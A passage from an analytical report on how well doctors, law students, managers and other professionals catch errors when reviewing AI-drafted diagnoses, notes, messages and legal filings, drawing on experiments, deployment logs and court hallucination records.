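Later experiments replaced the pretend AI with real language models. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to measure automation bias in doctors who use ChatGPT, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them and use ordinary references. Half of the doctors received the recommendations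 unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Doctors given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5%. These averages cover all six cases, but only three came with flawed advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the 14-point gap would rise to about 28 points on the flawed cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was presumably larger.

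The result is discouraging for employers who hope training will solve the problem. But the training may have helped somewhat. As Sánchez points out, every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so nobody knows how untrained doctors would have done.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued in reply to the trial by Qazi and colleagues that any wrong information would have lowered the doctors' scores, whether or not it came from an AI. Some evidence supports them. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice impaired physicians' accuracy about as much when it was attributed to a human expert as when it was attributed to an AI. "Automation bias" may therefore be a misleading name for part of what the trial measured. The objection matters less to the question of whether review works, because a reviewer who trusts a wrong AI answer as much as they would trust a colleague's still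 fails to catch it.

A second problem with the comparison is that both experiments compare results under wrong advice with results under right advice, so each gap combines the harm from bad advice with the help from good advice. Studies with an unaided baseline suggest that the harm is real. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below what participants achieved without recommendations.

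In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. The unaided readings provided a similar baseline for the errors that reviewers find hardest to see, those the software fails to flag. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the study had only ten readers and a test set with many errors. But the result means that a missing prompt can mislead a reviewer as badly as a false one.

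### Errors in drafted messages and notes

Many doctors now use AI to draft replies to patients' online portal messages. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a mistyped drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

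*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, from the PcMED Project, reports that 20 doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty AI drafts on average. At least 13 doctors missed each error, only five noticed the problem with the child's message, and only one corrected all four drafts. Yet 90% of the doctors said afterwards that they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

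Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged, and at least 65% missed each error. At least a fifth of the doctors therefore edited the draft but left the error in, and an oversight log would mark those drafts as edited.

The experiment had no group of doctors who wrote their replies from scratch. Some doctors might have missed the child's symptoms even without a draft, so the catch rate fairly measures how well the review worked but not how much harm the drafts did.

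Emergency doctors in Seoul did better, though on a single error. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, asked six of them to write discharge notes for 50 past cases, first without help and then, after an hour's break, by editing AI drafts. The researchers planted no errors, but their audit found one draft that recorded a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Five of the doctors removed the false entry, and the least experienced doctor did not.

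These doctors had already written a note about the same patient that day, an advantage that reviewers usually lack. They could also check the splint against the record in front of them, whereas a doctor can recognise outdated vaccination advice only by knowing the current advice.

The audit also found that six drafts left something out. The doctors' unaided notes for those cases omitted the same item 58% of the time, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that the missing details were not critical to safety. The researchers checked the edited notes only for the invented procedure, so the experiment doesn't show whether the doctors restored what the AI had omitted. This is a large gap in the evidence, because omissions made up most of the errors in AI-drafted notes in the simulations Kuhn summarised.

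### AI-assisted review of default judgments

The best legal experiment comes closer to a full comparison, with scores for people alone, the AI alone and people using the AI. It concerns default judgments, which courts grant to a plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond. Only 6% of defendants respond in debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, so court staff are often the only people who check whether the claim is sound. They spend about four minutes on each case, and a typical file is about 55 pages long.

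In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that uses the language model GPT-4.1 to check such files against seven requirements. For example, a company that has bought someone's debt must show that it owns the debt and that the time limit for suing has not passed. The assistant recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each part of a requirement and links to the quotation or table that supports its answer, so the reviewer can check it against the original page.

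The 66 participants were law students, who took 80 minutes of training and then had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. The researchers randomly chose who would see the assistant's recommendations. They did not plant errors in those recommendations, but identified the mistakes the assistant made using an answer key based on three independent readings of each file.

| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
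|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim within the time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the original lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Valid sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
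| Average | 88% | 93% | 94% |

Students with the assistant were about five points more accurate than students without it and spent about 26% less time on each requirement. The largest gains came on requirements that involve searching many pages for a particular fact, where the AI can find the page and a person can then read it in seconds.

The students corrected most of the assistant's wrong recommendations. But Worledge and colleagues also found some over-reliance, in that unaided students tended to do slightly better on the items the assistant got wrong. The overall effect was still positive because the assistant was right far more often than it was wrong.

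When most files are sound, reviewers can miss defects and still have high overall accuracy. Eleven of the reviewed cases had flaws serious enough to rule out a judgment. Unaided students rejected eight of them, and students with the assistant rejected nine. The assistant made a bigger difference when the plaintiff had requested more money than the complaint allowed. Aided students caught 17 of 18 such cases, compared with 11 for the unaided group, but they also rejected a few more valid requests, so their overall accuracy on that requirement barely changed.

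The participants were law students, whereas court staff may have handled hundreds of these cases. The software also marked any requirement that a student left unanswered after ten minutes as satisfied, which could have reduced the number of errors caught by the slower, unaided group. The study is still some of the strongest evidence that professionals can review AI output well if they have enough time, a checklist and a direct link to the evidence.

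### Managers who review the work of an "AI employee"

Researchers have paid less attention to business reviewers. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (July 2026), Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) tested whether managers check a document less carefully if they think of the AI that wrote it as a member of staff. They recruited 1,261 managers and executives in human resources and finance, and got 813 usable responses.

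In a trial publicly registered as *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), personnel and finance managers each had 20 minutes to review five documents with planted errors. The registration gives job descriptions as an example for the personnel managers and budgets or expense documents for the finance managers. Managers in the same field saw the same documents. The researchers told some managers that an AI tool had written them, others that a human employee called Alex had, and the rest that ALEX-3, an AI employee under their supervision, had.

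*Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, by Krass, reports that labelling the AI an employee rather than a tool made no statistically significant difference on average. The exception was managers whose organisations already list AI agents on their org charts, about 23% of those surveyed. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that these managers caught about 16% fewer errors when they believed an AI employee had written the documents than when they believed an AI tool had. They were also more likely to ask someone else to check the work.

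BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a summary of the team's Harvard Business Review article, gives the drop as 18% and does not limit it to that group. Readers could easily conclude that calling an AI an employee makes managers in general less careful, but the average result does not support that.

Even the narrower finding is tentative. If 23% of the usable responses came from firms with AI on the organisation chart, only about 60 managers from those firms were assigned each label. A difference in one subgroup can arise by chance even when there is none overall. The researchers assigned the labels at random but could not do the same with managers' firms, and firms that put AI on the chart may differ in other ways, such as how much work they already delegate to it.

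If the effect is real, it may be because the label changes whom people blame for an error. Wiles compares it to naming a spreadsheet Steve, after which a user might blame Steve for an error they would once have called their own. One manager told the researchers that when errors occur, colleagues ask why Kevin, an AI agent, made a mistake.

Asking for a second review could be a sensible precaution, but Krass reports that 45% of managers in the control group did so when it was costly, compared with 98% when it was free. The experiment's task, reviewing a budget with planted mistakes, was also simpler than most financial review. With a credit memo or an audit file, the reviewer may have to compare several documents to find what is missing.

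### Warnings, explanations and links to evidence

Software might help reviewers who can't check everything equally carefully by directing their attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a rating for each case, shown as a number and a red, amber or green light. The researchers calculated each rating by averaging those from three language models from different families.

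Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 points higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be small or substantial. Because the same doctors received both cues, the trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light.

The traffic light may also work better on seeded errors than on natural ones. When researchers replace a model's correct answer with a wrong one, other good models will probably disagree with the replacement and turn the light red. A strong model's own mistakes are often on hard or misleading cases, where the other models are more likely to make the same mistake. The light would then be green on a wrong answer, and a reviewer who had learned to trust it might check less than they would without it. A trial using a model's natural errors would show how often that happens.

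An explanation is another possible remedy, since a reviewer may spot a flaw in the AI's reasoning even if the conclusion sounds plausible, but the results conflict. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several formats for explaining a radiology diagnosis, and a description of the reasoning helped physicians find and correct the model's errors. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can raise trust without helping anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in incorrect recommendations.

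These results may differ because only some explanations give the reviewer something to check. An AI's explanation for a pneumonia diagnosis might be that the symptoms fit, which sounds reasonable whether or not the diagnosis is right. If the explanation instead mentions a shadow in the lower left lung, the radiologist can look there. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which free-form explanations increased reliance on wrong recommendations, and others in which links to relevant evidence reduced it. They therefore included such links in their court assistant. But all the students who saw its recommendations also saw the links, so the experiment doesn't show how much the links contributed.

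Even links to evidence do little to help reviewers find what the AI overlooked. If the AI cites a page that seems to prove who owns a debt, the reviewer has no particular reason to look for a later page that contradicts it.

### Reviewers who are less accurate than the AI

Mandatory review is based on the assumption that the reviewer can improve on the AI. That assumption is weaker when the AI performs better than the reviewer, as it already does on some diagnostic tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft, October 2026) compared Microsoft's diagnostic system with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who had reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80%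 and 47%.

The comparison tested doctors against the AI, so it doesn't show how well they would have reviewed its answers. Doctors who replaced the AI's answers with their own would lower accuracy, but a doctor who can't solve a case may still recognise that a proposed answer is wrong, for instance because the patient had the relevant organ removed years ago.

Some arithmetic makes the condition precise. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of its right ones by replacing them with wrong ones. Then:

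accuracy after review = *a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *as*

Review raises accuracy only if *c*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *c* is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, *s* is the share of its right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones, and *a* is the AI's accuracy. The correction rate must be more than about five times the spoiling rate if the AI is right 83% of the time, and more than 99 times if it is right 99% of the time. In 1,000 cases, an AI that is 99% accurate makes ten errors. A reviewer who corrects five of them but spoils 1% of the 990 right answers introduces about ten new errors, leaving about 15 in total.

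The default-judgment experiment allows a rough estimate of these rates. The assistant alone averaged about 93% and students using it about 94%, a gain of roughly one percentage point that Worledge and colleagues did not find statistically significant. If the students corrected more than half of the assistant's errors, as reported, they must also have overturned about 3% or more of its correct recommendations, or their score would have been higher. On whether the amount requested matched the complaint, they scored two percentage points below the AI alone.

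For that small gain, students with the assistant spent about 37 seconds on each requirement, or a little over four minutes per case, judging from the reported time savings. The court's staff now take about as long without AI. Whether an extra point of accuracy is worth four minutes depends on how much harm the errors do. A wrongly granted judgment can lead to the seizure of part of someone's wages, while a wrongly rejected request may only mean that a debt buyer has to file again. A reviewer who introduces several minor errors for every serious one they catch can therefore still be worth having.

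Results for the Korean discharge notes were similar. Independent doctors rated the unedited AI drafts at 4.45 out of 5 for correctness, the edited versions at 4.38 and the notes written without AI at 4.20. Editing made the drafts more concise but seemed to make them slightly less correct and less complete. This decline may not be real, because the raters had seen each AI draft six times, and when Song and colleagues counted only the first viewing, the differences in correctness and completeness were no longer significant. Either way, editing did not measurably improve correctness, even though five of the six doctors removed the most obvious error.

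In a diagnostic trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found an even larger gap between the AI and the people using it. According to Sánchez, 50 physicians scored a median of 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians would have done much better if they had adopted the model's answers, but they were using it as a reference, not approving a finished answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that a later randomised trial of GPT-4 did find a modest improvement in physicians' performance.

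Sánchez suggests that the difference depends on how much effort a check takes. A radiologist can inspect the spot that the software has marked on a mammogram. Checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so a doctor who would have got the case wrong may also misjudge the AI's answer. No experiment has tested this directly, but the court results are consistent with it: students who could look up the quoted page did not do much worse than a more accurate AI. The case for review is therefore strongest where the reviewer has something independent to check against or knows something that the AI doesn't, and weakest where they can only add a less accurate second opinion.

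### Why catch rates may be lower when errors are rare

The AI output was wrong in half of the cases for one group in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues, 30% of the test mammograms in the Dratsch experiment and 22% of the patient messages in the Biro experiment. Including this many errors keeps the experiments to a practical size. If an AI made one error in every 1,000 outputs, reviewers would have to check 50,000 outputs to encounter 50 errors.

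But reviewers probably behave differently when errors are that rare. A doctor who has signed 400 sound notes in a row has less reason to suspect the next one than a doctor who has just found a mistake in the second of six cases. Biro and colleagues suggest that their participants' vigilance may have declined because most of the drafts were fine, even though almost a quarter were faulty. Reviewers could therefore catch fewer than one-third of the errors made by a tool that rarely fails.

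The incentive to check also weakens as the tool improves. At the 45 seconds estimated earlier for reading an AI-drafted note, a clinician whose tool makes one serious error in 500 notes would read for more than six hours, on average, per error. With a catch rate of one-third, that rises to about 19 hours per error caught. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon similarly conclude, in research described in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, that organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee an AI as it becomes more reliable.

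Other differences could make real reviewers better than experimental ones. A doctor who has met the patient may remember that there was no splint. Real patients and real liability give people more reason to take care than an exercise does, although researchers are still studying how accountability affects decisions. Researchers may also plant subtler errors than the software tends to make. Experiments can show that competent professionals miss AI errors under reasonable conditions, but the miss rates they measure do not carry over to a particular hospital or law firm.

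The Los Angeles court provides a rare comparison between an experiment and daily work on the same task, although the daily work did not involve AI. Worledge and colleagues took a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment and found six with defects that should have prevented a judgment. The court had granted all 92. In the experiment, law students without AI rejected eight of eleven defective requests. The court's expert reviewers evidently caught fewer errors than these novices, but they had about four minutes and no standard checklist, while the students had ten minutes, a checklist and recent training.

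Experiments that last a few hours also can't show what happens after months of use, when reviewers may learn a tool's weaknesses or stop looking for them. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court to find out. Long use could even erode the skill reviewers need. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. When they worked without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced an AI detection tool and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods and had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the fall.

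## What records of deployed tools show about checking in daily practice

Clinicians edit most of the notes that AI scribes draft and ignore most AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Hospitals can count the words a clinician changed, time how long a note was open for editing, and see whether the clinician used a draft. But they seldom establish which drafts were wrong, so these records rarely show what share of the errors clinicians caught.

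### How much clinicians change in drafted notes

UC Davis Health, a hospital system in California, ran a two-month pilot of an AI scribe in 2024. The 31 physicians who volunteered used it for 7,545 notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, obtained editing figures from the vendor, but technical problems limited these to 960 individual notes. Physicians left 143 of the 960 (14.9%) unedited. In the median note, they changed 9% of the words.

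Family practice and internal medicine supplied 935 of the 960 notes, so the result may not hold for other specialties. In the 21 notes from ear, nose and throat doctors, the median change was 34%. Individual physicians differed even more, with averages ranging from 1.9% to 69.3% of words, so the overall median of 9% is a poor guide to how much any one physician edits.

Clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, also varied widely in how they edited AI draft notes. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, counted everyday and clinical terms in the draft and final versions of 71,173 note sections by 241 clinicians. They then grouped the 207 clinicians who had contributed more than ten sections. In the largest group, of 175 clinicians, the count stayed the same in 5.5% of sections. For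 four clinicians, it didn't change in any section. Those four may have edited words that the researchers didn't count, but a hospital worried about clinicians bypassing review would learn more from asking them how they review than from investigating one unedited note.

Kang and Zhang (2026), who work for the scribe vendor Knowtex, report in *KnowBench* that clinicians kept 97.99% of the text its software drafted, across more than one million signed encounters. This figure can't be compared directly with the much higher rate of editing reported at UC Davis, because the two measures differ. Knowtex counts only the draft text that clinicians deleted or rewrote, while the UC Davis measure also counts the words they added and divides the total by the length of the final note.

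The Melbourne study described earlier, *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, shows how much the measured amount of editing depends on the method used. Twenty doctors used a scribe for 248 patient visits. They deleted 2,274 of the drafts' 44,589 words and added 18,140. They kept about 95% of the draft by Knowtex's method, but changed more than a third of the note by the UC Davis method.

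Kang and Zhang acknowledge other limits. Some of the text that clinicians kept came from earlier visits, and some may have been template wording that they never intended to change. The company has not published how much of each final note the AI wrote or how retention varied between notes. A clinician could also keep 98% of a draft while correcting its only dangerous sentence.

### What clinicians change and why

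Many edits concern facts that affect treatment. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) sorted 713 edits from 200 notes written with two AI scribes at Irvine. Tests, procedures and orders were involved in 40.0% of the edits, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%, and some edits fell into more than one category. Only 7.2% replaced a lay term with a clinical one or the reverse. In one example, a clinician changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to 500 mg.

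This is good evidence that clinicians do more than tidy the prose. It doesn't show how often they edit drafts, because the researchers sampled only edited notes. They also did not check whether the drafts contained errors or whether the edits were correct.

In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the same team asked 30 Irvine clinicians why they edited the drafts. Seventeen mentioned keeping the record accurate. Some had seen a scribe attribute a spouse's transplant to the patient, or include a conversation about another patient's chemotherapy because a nurse had come into the room. But 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidentiary requirements, and 26 mentioned making the note more professional or quicker to read. One clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case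 the diagnosis turned out differently.

An edit rate counts a change of wording the same as a corrected dose, and it is hard to tell from the text alone whether an edit fixed an error. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced part of a draft, they added hedging more often than they removed it. Some of this hedging probably corrected the AI, since several interviewees complained that it turned their "possibly" into a firm diagnosis, but some may have been defensive.

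Other edits add information that the AI never had. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 encounters documented with a commercial scribe. They estimate that more than 45% of clinician-edited notes contain at least one change that the AI's inputs do not support. The clinician may have added a recent laboratory result, or something they saw during the examination but did not say aloud. These additions improve the note, but they do not correct errors in how the AI reported the conversation.

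In Melbourne, by contrast, most additions restored information that the AI had been given. The researchers found the same content in the transcripts for 722 of the doctors' 872 additions (83%). The scribe had apparently left these details out or covered them too briefly. This suggests that doctors do restore omissions in daily practice, which the Korean experiment on discharge notes did not test. But the researchers did not search the final notes for details that were still missing, so the study doesn't show what share of omissions the doctors caught. The authors' affiliations include the company that makes the scribe.

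### Why an edit is weak evidence of a caught error

The UC Davis physicians also rated the quality of 356 of their own drafts and found no problems in 68% of them. They left only 15% of notes unedited, so if the rated drafts were typical, they must have edited many notes in which they saw nothing wrong. Counting every edit as a caught error would therefore make the review look more effective than it was, and the software look worse.

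An unedited note is equally ambiguous, since the 14.9% may include both notes that physicians read line by line and notes they signed unread. A rise in unedited notes could mean that the software has improved or that physicians have stopped reading the drafts, and a hospital would have to check a sample of the notes to find out which.

Edited notes can still contain errors. In the Biro experiment, some doctors changed a drafted message but left its serious mistake in place. In another simulated test, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) found no significant improvement in quality of care measures after physicians edited AI-written notes.

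Physicians at UC Davis judged that 19 of the 356 live drafts (5.3%) contained an error that risked serious harm if nobody corrected it. At that rate, a physician who drafts twenty notes a day with the scribe would see about one such error a day. One draft included an instruction to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not proposed. Taylor and colleagues do not report whether such errors remained in the signed notes.

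The most common problem was omission. Physicians found omissions in 64 of the drafts (18%) and invented information in 41 (11.5%). The true share of omissions may be higher, since physicians could report only what they noticed. They rated their drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit and may have forgotten some details by then.

As O'Kane and colleagues point out, omissions are hard to find because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. A false statement is there on the screen, but if the draft leaves out the patient's weight loss, the doctor has to remember it from the conversation.

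Negative answers are particularly easy to omit. Clinicians in the Irvine interviews said they often had to add which symptoms the patient had denied. When a note doesn't mention chest pain, a later reader can't tell whether the patient said they had none or nobody asked. A template with a field for each expected answer would help by showing any omission as a blank.

O'Kane and colleagues cite older research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This result may not carry over to AI scribes, because speech recognition software often leaves a word that makes no sense in its sentence, while a language model's mistakes usually read as smoothly as the rest of the note.

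### How long clinicians spend on a note

The largest timing study, *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026), examined 315,242 notes from 14 emergency departments in the Virginia-based Inova health system. Clinicians wrote 26,583 of these notes with an AI scribe. For 164 clinicians, the researchers compared the time each spent editing notes with and without the scribe. The median was 19.2 minutes with it and 18.4 minutes without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The clinicians chose when to use the scribe, so the two sets of visits may have differed.

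The 19 minutes do not show how long the clinician spent checking the draft. The timer started when the clinician first typed or placed the cursor in the draft, so it missed any reading done before then. It also excluded any period of more than a minute without keyboard or mouse activity. The total probably includes work on parts of the note that the scribe did not draft.

The researchers also discarded notes that contained text but had an editing time of zero seconds, because they considered that time implausible. This is reasonable in a study of efficiency, since the zeros may come from faulty data. But clinicians may have signed some of these notes without opening them for editing, so anyone studying bypass would want to examine them first.

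At the reading and typing speeds assumed in the Melbourne study, a doctor needs about 2.3 minutes to read and edit each draft. This is roughly an eighth of the editing time in Virginia, though the two figures are not directly comparable because the notes and definitions differ. The Melbourne estimate leaves out time for thinking, looking things up and dealing with interruptions, all of which are common in an emergency department. A hospital that used it to set staffing levels could easily leave doctors too little time to check the drafts.

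Neither study assessed whether the final notes were accurate. Without that, longer editing could mean more careful review or simply worse drafts.

### Drafted replies to patients' messages

Clinicians have more freedom with AI-drafted messages because they can ignore the draft and write their own reply. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises several live pilots in the United States. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* analyses audit logs from a large health system in New York.

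| Setting | What the researchers counted | Share of drafts used | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary and specialty care, 119 staff | 21,323 drafts | 12% | Not measured from logs |
| Primary care and three specialties, 27 physicians at first, with 17 nurses added later | 10,178 drafts | 17.5% in total, 35.8% in the follow-up | Not measured from logs |
| Primary care and gastroenterology, 162 staff | 9,621 drafts | 20% on average | No change in reading, writing or reply time |
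| Primary care, 52 physicians with access to drafts and 70 without | 10,679 replies | Not reported | More reading time, no change in reply time |
| New York health system, 75 staff | Tens of thousands of messages | 19.4% | Median reply took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without |

These results don't amount to an override rate of 80% or more, partly because the New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response from anyone. A clinician may also pass over an accurate draft because it is too long, or because the patient only needs to hear "yes, that's fine". Staff in the New York study preferred concise drafts with plenty of information, and use rose from 12% to 20% as the developers refined their instructions to the AI.

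When clinicians use a draft, they usually change it. In the pilot with 10,178 drafts, they used 2.6% with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the need for edits before sending as nearly universal in live pilots.

This looks much better than the results of the experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which many doctors sent faulty drafts unchanged. But those doctors had to work from the draft, while clinicians in the pilots could choose which drafts to use. Much of the editing in the pilots may also have concerned tone. Physicians in one pilot complained that the drafts were too nice and too quick to suggest an appointment. The pilots' drafts contained no planted errors, so we can't tell whether the clinicians would have caught the serious mistakes in that experiment.

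How many unused drafts clinicians read is also difficult to determine, according to the New York researchers quoted by TechTarget. They estimate that reading both the draft and the patient's message takes 135% longer than reading the message alone. Reading time rose in the pilot that compared physicians with and without access to drafts, which suggests that physicians read at least some of them. The 162-person pilot found no increase in reading time.

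The time spent reading unused drafts could easily exceed the time saved by the others. According to NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, a reply that started from a draft took a median of 24 seconds less than one written from scratch, and staff used about one draft in five. Treating those medians as averages, the saving disappears if clinicians spend more than about six seconds on each draft they don't use. That is long enough to decide that a draft looks unhelpful, but too short to check it. The tool can therefore save time overall only if clinicians dismiss most drafts at a glance and properly read only the few they intend to send.

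### What people report about their own checking

Surveys can show that a tool makes work feel easier even when logs show no time saved. In the 162-person message pilot, staff reported significantly less mental workload and exhaustion, but the logs showed no change in the time they spent. In Virginia, average scores for perceived workload fell from 72 to 32 out of 100 after clinicians began using the scribe, while editing time per note stayed about the same. That fall is weak evidence, because only 25 of 329 clinicians answered the survey before the change and 15 after it. Work can become less tiring without becoming shorter, so the surveys may accurately reflect how people felt, but they are a poor guide to how long anyone spent checking.

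Claims about thoroughness need the same caution. Kang and Zhang describe the clinician's review as an exhaustive expert evaluation at every encounter, but they do not publish how long those reviews took. Review times would test this description directly, since they themselves say that high retention with almost no review time would be a sign of rubber-stamping.

In finance, *Human in the loop*, from Moody's, which sells compliance software, reports a survey of 600 risk and compliance professionals. Some 53% were using or trying out AI, 42% considered human oversight mandatory, and about 5% were comfortable with AI that works without any human involvement. The answers about oversight show what people think should happen, but not how often compliance officers opened the records behind an AI's conclusion or disagreed with it.

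Banks use software to flag payments that might involve money laundering, and some of it now also helps to decide which alerts are harmless. A bank could measure how investigators check these alerts by recording how long each alert was open and whether the investigator consulted the account history. A second investigator could then re-examine a random sample of the alerts that the first had closed. The sample matters because a wrongly closed alert, like an omission in a clinic note, gives nobody a reason to look at it again.

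Audit firms that keep the AI's draft of a workpaper could compare it with the signed version, as the Irvine researchers did with notes. The comparison would have the same weakness as an edit rate unless someone also traced a sample of the figures to the invoices or the ledger. Similarly, the share of AI-suggested contract changes that a lawyer accepts doesn't show whether the lawyer read the clauses that the AI left alone.

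In document review for lawsuits, lawyers sort large collections of files to find the relevant ones. To estimate how many were missed, a team can recheck a random sample of the files that the software and its reviewers set aside as irrelevant. If 10 of 1,000 sampled files turn out to be relevant, and the team set aside 200,000, it has probably missed about 2,000. This tests the software and the reviewers together. To assess them separately, the team would also need to know which of those files the software had marked as relevant before a reviewer overrode it.

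## What court files and public failures reveal about skipped checks

When a judge finds an invented case in a brief, the judge can order the lawyer to explain who wrote the brief and how they checked it. Court files contain some of the most detailed accounts of how professional review fails. In cases decided in 2026, lawyers left the checking to staff, gave it to another AI tool, or worked on a draft for hours without confirming what its sources said. The files don't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many lawyers file AI-assisted briefs or how many false citations go unnoticed.

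### The database of hallucination cases

Most published counts come from a database of court and tribunal decisions about hallucinations, which are false statements or sources that an AI invents. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the database. He includes a decision if the court discusses AI use more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material. He also includes a few decisions in which AI use remained an unconfirmed allegation. By 23 November 2026 he had identified 2,334 cases worldwide, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

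This total includes people representing themselves and lawyers who received only a warning or an order to explain, although news reports sometimes treat it as a count of sanctioned lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October and found 1,492 entries from the United States, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyer entries record a professional sanction, and 158 record a sum of money, with a median of $3,000.

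US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by the October download. Lawyers' growing use of AI probably explains much of the increase, but judges have also become more alert to false citations. Charlotin started the database only in April 2025 and relies partly on referrals, so he may have missed more of the early decisions than of the later ones.

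Some errors are also much more likely than others to enter the database. LawDistrict sorted 3,609 errors and found that 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations, as described in Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). These shares probably overstate how common invented cases are, because a judge can expose one with a quick search. In an opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Ninth Circuit on AI Hallucinations* (2026), three federal appeals judges warn that subtler inaccuracies may be more dangerous because lawyers and judges are less likely to notice them.

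To estimate how often lawyers file false citations, researchers would have to check a random sample of briefs, including those that nobody challenged. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) describes a similar audit in science, which covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many court cases, all things considered. He may be right about the errors that judges discover, but his database can't show how many they miss.

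### Who drafted, who signed and who checked

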